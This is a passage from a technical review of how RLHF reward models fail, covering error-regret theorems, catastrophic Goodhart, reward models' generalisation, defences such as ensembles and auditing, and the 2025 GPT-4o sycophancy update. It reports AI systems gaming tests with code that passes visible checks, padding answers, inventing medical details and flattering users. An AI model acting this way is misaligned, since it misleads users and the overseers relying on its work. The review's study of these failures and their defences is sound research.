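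Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a formula for how much a change of distribution can magnify an error like this:

average error under the policy ≤ C × root-mean-square error on the training data

C is based on the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data. It is the square root of the average squared ratio over the training data. In the example, the ratio is 1,000 for the unusual style and zero for refusals, so C = √(0.001 × 1,000²) = 31.6. The root-mean-square error is √(0.001 × 1.2²) = 0.038. Multiplying C by this error gives 1.2, which equals the error the policy ends up with.

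Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of one factor for new prompts and another for new answers. If each could magnify the error tenfold, together they could magnify it a hundredfold.

### How accurate is accurate enough

Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret limit L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. They measure error as a fraction of the range of true rewards. A single exception makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that reward model.

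Their first theorem shows that if the data give every possible case some positive probability, then for any L above zero, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. An answer that makes up a share D of the data adds D times its error to the average, so its own error can't exceed ε/D. As ε shrinks, the reward model has to be nearly right about every answer, even the rarest, and eventually its best policy is also good under the true reward. A similar theorem shows that when training includes a penalty, a sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best choice under that penalty.

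In the example, the harmful answer needs a score of 1 to tie with the refusal, which means an average error of 0.001. A reward model with a smaller average error can't score the harmful answer higher than the refusal. If the style made up only one in a million answers in the data, the average error would have to be below 0.000001 to guarantee this.

For training without a penalty, the general formula guarantees safety when

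ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D × L

The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The range of J is the gap in total reward between the best and worst policies, the range of R is the gap between the highest and lowest single rewards, and min D is the probability of the rarest case in the data. For one prompt with one answer, the terms before min D reduce to 1/√2, so with L = 1 the formula guarantees safety below an error of about 0.0007, compared with the exact threshold of 0.001. Fluri and colleagues show that no general bound of this form could allow an error more than √2 times larger.

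The guarantee is useless for a language model because it depends on min D. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. Even if the data covered them all equally, the permitted error would be far too small to achieve or measure.

If developers instead fix ε in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and uses only cases that make up less than ε of the data. The proof constructs a reward model that matches the true reward except on the cases this policy uses, which it scores just above the best true reward. The error on each of those cases is at most about 1, so the average error stays below ε, but the bad policy now gets the highest score from the reward model.

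Sometimes no choice of data helps. Suppose ε is 0.001 and there are 1,000 policies with regret of at least L, each of which writes every answer in its own style. Because the policies have no answers in common, their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one has a share of 0.001 or less. A reward model can overrate that policy's answers without exceeding the permitted error. Collecting more examples of this style would only reduce the share left for the others. In general, 1/ε such policies are enough to make every data distribution unsafe. Halving ε doubles the number required, but harmful answers can be written in a great many styles.

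For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also show that a data distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. In the two-answer example, each answer's share of the data must exceed ε, because overrating the harmful answer by 1 or underrating the refusal by 1 would make them tie. Writing down the inequalities requires the true reward, which developers don't have, so this test works only in theory and in toy problems.

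### What the KL penalty changes

The KL penalty discourages answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Preference data usually mix answers from several sources, so the unusual style may be much rarer in the reference policy's answers than in the data. Suppose the reference policy uses it once in a million answers. The score gap is 0.2, so under the exact solution to the RLHF problem, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(0.2/λ).

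| λ | Factor by which the harmful answer's odds grow | Its probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55 | 0.005% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.0145 | about 980,000 | 49% |
| 0.01 | about 485 million | 99.8% |

Switching entirely to the harmful answer moves the policy by log(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. At λ = 0.05 the penalty for this is 0.69, more than the 0.2 gain in score. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.14, so the policy gains by switching. The threshold is λ = 0.2/13.8, or about 0.0145. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use the same threshold in a model with any number of rare, overrated answers, where it depends only on their combined probability and the score gap.

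The penalty at λ = 0.05 works here because the reward model's error is modest. If the reward model scored the unusual style at 2, the harmful answer would dominate again, even though the average error on the preference data would still be only 0.002.

Fluri and colleagues turn this into a theorem about RLHF itself. It assumes that people compare answers written by the reference policy, which gives every answer some probability. If for every prompt there is a bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, the data are unsafe, whatever mix of prompts the developers choose. To make the policy give such an answer half the time, the reward model has to score it above the good answer by about λ log(1/p), where p is its reference probability. In terms of the example, this mistake adds

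p × (1 + λ log(1/p))

to the average error. As p shrinks, the logarithm grows slowly and p falls quickly, so the total goes to zero. Even at λ = 1, a very strong penalty, an answer with a probability of one in a million needs a score of 14.8, and the resulting average error is 0.000015. The theorem measures error in predicted choices instead of scores, but the reason it holds is much the same.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

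The rare-style argument requires a reward model that makes one large mistake in a particular place. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider errors of every size, spread over all the answers a policy might give. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask whether a small KL divergence is enough to limit the error.

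Whether a small reward-model error can cause a large failure depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as with financial returns. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

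To construct such a policy, pick a very high score t and adjust the probabilities so that answers scoring above t appear a fraction c/t of the time. Each of them scores at least t, so together they add at least c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(score > t))

Suppose c = 10, and compare a heavy tail, where P(score > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential one, where it is exp(−t).

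| Score t | Share of answers above t after the change | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

In each row the average score rises by about 10 or more. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for this goes to zero, because answers with enormous scores are rare but still common enough that making them slightly more likely adds little divergence. With the exponential tail, the divergence needed stays near 10 nats.

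True reward barely changes along the way if its tail is light. For a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation 1, the KL ceiling that Aouad and colleagues used limits the change to 0.07 in the last row. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward stays where it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The policy ends up no better than the reference policy, but the theorem doesn't imply that it ends up much worse.

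Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to rise together when λ is fixed, which leaves room for true improvement. They worry more about developers who hold the KL divergence at a target value. Once the average score is very large, the most efficient way to raise it further without exceeding the target may be to make a few overrated answers more extreme and let ordinary quality decline.

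### When errors and quality are related

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is independent of the true reward, both have light tails, and the true reward is unbounded. But independence is hard to justify, and light-tailed error can be harmful without it. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward is normally distributed, and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average. These errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a larger spread than the true reward. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling answers, so harder optimisation stops finding better ones.

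Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the drop in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Answers with large reward-model errors may have features that raise the score and make the answers worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases without independence. In the first, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among answers whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average true reward is about

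m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

This is positive whenever the true reward varies more than the error, so optimisation still helps. If the error varies more and tends to be high where quality is low, it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the true reward falls by 0.25 for each point of proxy score. Such a proxy would mislead from the start, so it can't explain why quality first rises and then falls.

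In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the true reward is smallest. Selecting for a proxy score above a high threshold m then drives the true reward to its minimum, in proportion to 1/m to the power b − 1, where b is now larger for lighter tails. With b = 3, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the average true reward by a factor of 100. A lighter tail makes the decline faster, which is the opposite of what is usually expected. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished useless overoptimization from harmful overoptimization and linked the difference to the tail of the error. The later result shows that the relationship between the error and the true reward also matters.

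### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the chat model's text, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are weak evidence about a policy that starts out writing ordinary language.

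Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text. The chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write that sequence. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, whereas the heavy-tailed theorem describes policies that gain a lot of reward at a small KL divergence.

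These tests measured scores rather than errors, because the true reward is unknown, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a policy to search for unusual token sequences that a reward model overrates, the distribution of scores developed a heavier upper tail. The score from the targeted reward model kept rising with KL divergence, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A tail that looks light in ordinary samples may therefore be a poor guide to the answers that strong optimisation will reach.

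### Stricter penalties and better-chosen labels

KL divergence can stay small while a policy makes a rare answer thousands of times more likely. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but raises the magnification factor C, computed relative to the reference policy, to 10. One remedy is to penalise the chi-squared divergence, C² − 1, directly.

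In the rare-style example, a chi-squared penalty with a weight of 0.01 lets the harmful answer's probability grow only elevenfold, to about one in 90,000, whereas the KL penalty with the same weight lets it reach 99.8%. But like a larger λ, the chi-squared penalty limits true improvements just as much.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that a penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. The paper's penalty covers the situations the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. It produced higher true reward than the standard penalty in every test environment.

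Zhang and colleagues study Rényi divergences, a family that includes the logarithm of C² and, as a limiting case, KL divergence. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that limiting any divergence in the family that is stricter than KL also limits how far the proxy reward can rise. They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising the proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power to create heavy tails. With the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, but with the stricter penalties it rose and levelled off. The stricter divergences are never smaller than KL, and every run used the same penalty weight, so part of the benefit may come from penalising the policy more.

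Another approach, described in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), changes the reward model so that it scores answers cautiously where the data are inconclusive. The method's guarantee requires the data to cover only one high-quality policy well, not every possible answer. The chatbot example easily meets that condition because 99.9% of the data are refusals. But the guarantee also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

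Developers can also look for the rare answers before training. Dandapanthula and colleagues first optimise a provisional policy against the flawed reward. They then sample answers from that policy, giving extra weight to less likely ones, and ask for accurate labels on the sampled answers. In their model with K rare bad answers, this requires on the order of K log K labels, and no other way of choosing answers can do substantially better. If the reference policy gives the bad answers a combined probability p, sampling from the reference policy instead requires about 1/p times as many labels.

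The researchers tested the method on trivia questions where the user believed a wrong answer and an AI judge rewarded agreement with the user. The starting model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the starting model's typical answers, but 2.1% after 256 labels chosen by the new method. The researchers calculated the optimal policy exactly instead of training one, and each label corrected only the answer it belonged to. A real reward model would generalise from its labels, so labelling typical answers might help more than this test suggests.

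### How much weight to give the worst case

The main objection to the theorems on error-regret mismatch is that neural networks usually generalise better than worst-case analysis predicts. The theorems use a definition of safety that covers every reward model with a low average error, including ones that no real training run would produce. A reward model that has learned to penalise bomb-making instructions in English and French may well penalise them in an emoji-filled version too. Fluri and colleagues accept this objection. They call their results weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use, and leave open how many real failures error-regret mismatch causes.

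The theorems also assume that training finds the best policy under the reward model, but real training reinforces only the answers it samples. If it sampled one answer for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, a style that appears in one in a million answers would have about a 3% chance of being sampled at all. Longer runs sample far more answers, and a policy can drift gradually towards an unusual style, but training probably still misses many possible exploits.

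A reward model has to generalise well almost everywhere, because a policy that searches well can exploit a single mistake. Suppose the model scores each of 1,000 rare styles correctly with a probability of 99.5%, independently of the others. The chance that it scores all of them correctly is only 0.7%.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers it was trained to refuse. That is plausible for some jailbreaks, but others can work because training included nothing like the prompt. In those cases, the reward model might have scored the harmful answer correctly if it had come up in training.

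An experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues with medical notes gives better evidence that the mismatch occurs in practice. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a second model scored how complete they were. The scoring model overrated notes that included invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a small sample was unlikely to reveal the problem. The researchers had another model revise the scoring instructions after seeing eight typical notes with reference scores, and then trained the note-writing model with DPO. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8%, and overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they chose the eight notes with their own method instead,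 the share was 1.0% and quality was 0.658, both slightly better than the original model's results.

The reference scores came from a stronger AI model, not physicians, and the scoring model followed written instructions instead of learning from people's choices. But nobody designed the scoring model's mistake to fit a theorem, and ordinary training increased the share of notes it affected from under 2% to almost 20%.

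## Reward models scoring unfamiliar prompts and answers

Researchers can test a reward model before training a policy on it. They take pairs of answers for which someone has already chosen the better one, and count how often the reward model scores that answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Open reward models often reach 70% to 80% on pairs from the same source as their training data. Accuracy usually falls on pairs from elsewhere, and how far it falls depends on what has changed.

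### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Explicit reward models are the usual kind, trained separately, while implicit ones are the rewards implied by policies trained with DPO.

The researchers built explicit and implicit reward models from three open language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on one of three datasets: HH-RLHF, which records people's choices between an Anthropic assistant's replies; Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models; or UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 makes the choices. They then tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training set, the explicit models' accuracy fell from 76.6%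 on familiar data to 66.3% on unfamiliar data. The implicit models' accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.5%, losing about half of their advantage over guessing.

Lin and colleagues report that the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52.4% of tests on familiar data and 95.2% of tests on unfamiliar data. Their headline figures, a mean drop of 3% and a maximum of 7%, measure how far the implicit models trailed the explicit ones in accuracy. The shift to unfamiliar data itself reduced accuracy by three to four times the mean gap between the models.

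Some of that loss may come from harder test sets. For a fairer comparison, each column of this table keeps the test set fixed and varies the training data for the smallest explicit model.

| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% |

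A reward model does not always do worse on data from a new source. The model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Chatbot Arena as the model trained on Chatbot Arena data, perhaps because UltraFeedback is many times larger. On HH-RLHF, it did much worse than the model trained on that dataset. Many HH-RLHF comparisons are about harmlessness, so the standard for judging answers probably changed along with the text.

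Two further tests changed either the prompts or the answers, but not both. For the prompt shift, the researchers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with choices from the same group of labellers. For the response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had a different model, Llama 3 8B, write the answers. The explicit model scored higher than the implicit one under both shifts.

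Changes to the answers may reduce a reward model's accuracy more than changes to the prompts. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy was 72.3% on familiar data and 70.3% when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages. Accuracy fell to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. Random words also make answers harder for people to judge, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, sensitivity to changes in the answers is more worrying than sensitivity to changes in the prompts, because reinforcement learning mainly changes the answers.

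Reward models can rely less on familiar material in newer benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts from people instead of reusing prompts from existing tests. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models. RewardBench 2 is also harder by design, so the gap doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a particular user would prefer, and even the best model scores below 76% in every subject area.

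### The same answers in different words

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from the original RewardBench and altered them in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some alterations were ordinary, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of incorrect code. They tested ten of the top models on RewardBench, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell substantially across models of every size, and some alterations reduced it to well below 50%.

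In every maths pair, the correct solution happened to put its final result in a box, while the wrong solution gave its result under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the reward model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. That is still well above chance, so the model was responding partly to the mathematics, but part of its high benchmark score had come from the formatting.

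### Several rules fit the same choices

The maths pairs are an example of underspecification, in which more than one rule fits the data. Suppose the correct, clear answers in a preference dataset are also the long, confident ones. One reward model learns to score correctness and clarity, and another learns to score length and confidence. The two models might score four answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" as follows.

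| Answer | Like the training data? | "Correct and clear" model | "Long and confident" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. Parliament chose the site in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Sydney, I think? | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra, I think. | No | 2 | 0 |
| Sydney. It is the country's largest city and the seat of its national government. | No | 0 | 2 |

Both models predict that people will choose the first answer over the second 88% of the time, so they have the same training loss and the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. On the last two answers, the first model predicts an 88% preference for the correct answer, while the second predicts an 88% preference for the wrong one.

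Blends of the two rules fit the training pairs just as well. If a reward model adds w₁ points for a correct, clear answer and w₂ for a long, confident one, the training pairs only determine that w₁ + w₂ = 2. They don't determine w₁ − w₂, which is the score gap between the last two answers.

Pairs that the two rules rank differently would show which rule is correct, but a few of them would barely change the average loss, like the rare style in the chatbot example.

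Reward models pick up surface features because they help predict what people will choose. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers also gave the models each reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal, the best score rose to 0.84. The same features could make predictions worse on data where length or refusal goes with different qualities.

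The direction of a length bias also depends on the data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that several reward models trained on maths solutions gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions, even though all the solutions compared were preferred answers. Researchers usually worry about the opposite bias, in which reward models overrate long answers.

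### How the scoring method selects a rule

Explicit and implicit reward models are a practical example of underspecification. Developers can train both on the same data, with the same loss, starting from the same language model, so that they differ only in how they compute the score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why this difference is enough to change how they generalise.

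A language model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model computes its score from this list. If the representations stay fixed, one training step on a recorded pair changes the score of any other answer by

η × g × h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

Here h is the representation, the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, η is the step size, and g is the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. A new answer's score rises if its representation is more like that of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either.

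An implicit reward depends on the probability the language model gives to an answer's exact words. In the simplest case, every answer is a single token, and the model scores it by taking the dot product of that token's vector and the prompt's representation. The loss for a preference pair depends only on the difference between the two tokens' scores, so training changes only those two tokens' vectors. Tokens that never appeared in the data keep their old vectors, and their implicit rewards stay equal. Accuracy on pairs of these tokens therefore stays at 50%, however long training continues.

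On longer answers, implicit reward models can do worse than guessing. They compute reward from the probability a language model gives an answer. Words that would fit at the same point in a sentence compete for probability, so raising the reward of one sentence can lower the reward of its paraphrase. Razin and colleagues tested this by training explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. Both kinds learned perfectly to score four ways of agreeing above four ways of disagreeing. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

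Real preference data gave a more mixed picture. These are average accuracies for six language models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs with paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row qualifies the 2024 result. Explicit models coped better with new wording, but implicit ones were ten points better on new subjects, an advantage that Razin and colleagues do not explain. When trained on maths alone, both kinds scored about 97% on new maths pairs but between 50% and 52% on chat and code, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

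They also tested a popular alternative explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a puzzle that required finding a route through a network that visits every point once, implicit models recognised 99.3% of correct routes but produced none, so they evidently didn't have to learn to write correct answers in order to recognise them.

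### What one reward model learned

Accuracy alone doesn't show which features of a text raise its score. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025, presented at AAAI) examined two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier version was trained on three datasets, and the later one on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 marked which of 19 features each text had, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant.

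Training mostly had the intended effect. Harmlessness went from lowering the score by 0.85 points to raising it by 2.09, while the bonus for eloquence shrank from 1.40 points to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.09 means that people should choose the harmless answer 89% of the time. But the remaining bonus for eloquence is still considerable. For two answers that differ only in eloquence, the formula predicts that people would choose the eloquent one 69% of the time.

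The reward model's agreement with people's choices on HH-RLHF rose from 57% in the earlier version to 74% in the later one. The later version still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs, although it had been trained on this dataset. It corrected many of the earlier version's mistakes, but in 8% of pairs it disagreed with people where the earlier version had agreed.

Some of these disagreements probably reflect doubtful labels. GPT-4 rated the two replies as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. In the rest, its rating matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions scored correctly, but in only 34% of those that both scored incorrectly. Revel and colleagues also found that the later model's scores differed from human choices more often when the rejected reply had good qualities or the chosen one had bad ones. But GPT-4 and the reward model may instead share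 a bias, since both learned from large amounts of similar text, and the study can't rule that out.

The researchers also rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone, keeping the meaning. Agreement fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred reply became less positive in tone, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 13%. The effect was much smaller than the worst ones in *reWordBench*, but the rewriting was much gentler.

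### High scores for meaningless text

Some errors involve features that nobody would think to list. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that leading reward models can score meaningless text above reference answers written by GPT-5. One of these models ranked first on *RewardBench 2*. Random text scored very low, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't produce a high score.

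The finding probably poses little direct risk to standard RLHF, as with the unlikely token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found. It matters more as a warning about benchmarks, because a reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still give its highest scores to something worthless.

### Training on paraphrases

To make a reward model less sensitive to rewording, Wu and colleagues trained it to give each answer and its paraphrase similar scores, then tested it on the other alterations too. With this training, the accuracy lost when chat pairs were altered fell from 15.3 points to 7.9 on ordinary pairs, and from 16.6 to 8.7 on a harder set.

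Part of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the unaltered pairs. On ordinary chat pairs, the repair lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 90.5% on the unaltered versions but raised it from 78.3% to 82.6% on the altered ones, which is a good trade. On safety questions, the repaired model's scores changed less with the wording, but it was less accurate even on altered pairs, at 73.1% against 75.3% for the original model. When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to improve a language model's answers, the repaired one led to the better answer in up to 59% of comparisons.

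### Causal reward models

Yang and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant features without naming them in advance. Their causal reward model, CausalRM, splits the hidden representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second scorer is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. This is meant to put everything relevant to quality in the first part and features such as length in the second. A penalty also limits how much information the first part can hold.

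The researchers tested three shifts, including unfamiliar maths and dialogue datasets. On the unfamiliar maths datasets, CausalRM scored 85.6% and a standard reward model scored 83.0%. These datasets were evidently easier than the familiar ones, where the standard model scored only 67.9%. On the unfamiliar dialogue datasets, CausalRM scored 62.3% and the standard model 59.7%, so most of the drop from familiar data remained even with CausalRM.

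The third shift was artificial, and there the benefit was much larger. The researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. On familiar dialogue, the standard reward model lost 11.4 points and CausalRM lost only 1.7. The result is encouraging, but the phrase predicted people's choices in the training data just as a real mark of quality would, so the method can't guarantee that it will discard the right features in other cases.

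A reward model's accuracy on new datasets also doesn't fully predict how a policy trained against it will perform. The study included InfoRM, an earlier method that filters out information irrelevant to the reward. Its accuracy on unfamiliar maths pairs was 82.5%, almost the same as the standard model's 83.0%. But a policy trained with the standard reward model solved 83.1% of problems from those datasets, while one trained with InfoRM solved 49.9%, down from 80.0% before reinforcement learning.

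### Ensembles and averaged models

Developers can train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. If each of k models has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging the scores of five reward models reduces the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 23%, and adding more models can't raise it above 29%. Models trained on the same preference data are likely to share errors. Five copies of the "long and confident" model would all score the wrong answer about Sydney higher, and their agreement would make that score seem reliable.

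Averaging the reward models' parameters takes less compute than running an ensemble because it leaves only one model to run. In their review of earlier research, Oprea and Bâra write that ensembles and averaged models are both more robust under distribution shift but still have some exploitable blind spots.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble with several other defences. The distribution shift was in the answers, which changed as reinforcement learning raised their scores. In a writing task, a policy could gain reward by padding its answers, and in a coding task, by writing code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

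| Training | Average answer length (tokens) | Coding answers that gamed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 142 | 3.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 261 | 43.7% |
| With an ensemble | 219 | 40.6% |
| With a reward model retrained on known exploits | 184 | 32.3% |
| With auditing | 157 | 18.4% |

The ensemble helped, but test-gaming was still more than ten times as common as before training. A related method, which retrains the reward model on answers that reward models disagree about, left the rate at 36.4%. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that the models had all learned from the same data.

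### Auditing during training

The last row of the table shows Beigi and colleagues' own method, which first trains one model to exploit a fixed reward model and a second, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During RLHF, the auditor then reduces the reward of any answer that looks like an exploit. Unlike a KL penalty, this has little effect on most good answers. Genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward, while exploits kept 5% to 7%. Summary quality and the share of coding problems solved were both slightly higher than with standard reinforcement learning.

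The reward model's internal activity contained information that its score did not. The researchers collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, which averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The auditor estimated how likely each answer was to be genuine, and its estimates averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits.

The auditor can also fail outside its own training distribution. One trained on padded answers was good at detecting agreement with users who were wrong, but its ROC-AUC on test-gaming was only 0.55, barely better than guessing. Used during training, it reduced gaming from 61.3% to 51.6%, whereas an auditor trained on coding exploits reduced it to 19.6%. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals, and Beigi and colleagues note that it may not catch failures caused by the preference data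 themselves. If raters preferred a bad kind of answer, the auditor learns from examples in which that answer counts as genuine.

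## When approval departs from truth: sycophancy and the 2025 GPT-4o update

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still reward the wrong answers, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that is correct. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. The best-documented case in a product is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

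### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

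In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on an excessive focus on short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

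The post gives no weights, but a made-up example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a flattering answer earns 0.10 less total reward than a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.04 to the flattering answer's reward. The frank answer stays ahead by 0.06 after any one change, but the flattering answer is ahead by 0.02 after all three, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the reversal. With a KL penalty weight of λ = 0.05, training on the original reward would divide the odds of flattery by 7.4. Training with one change would divide them by 3.3, and training with all three would multiply them by 1.5.

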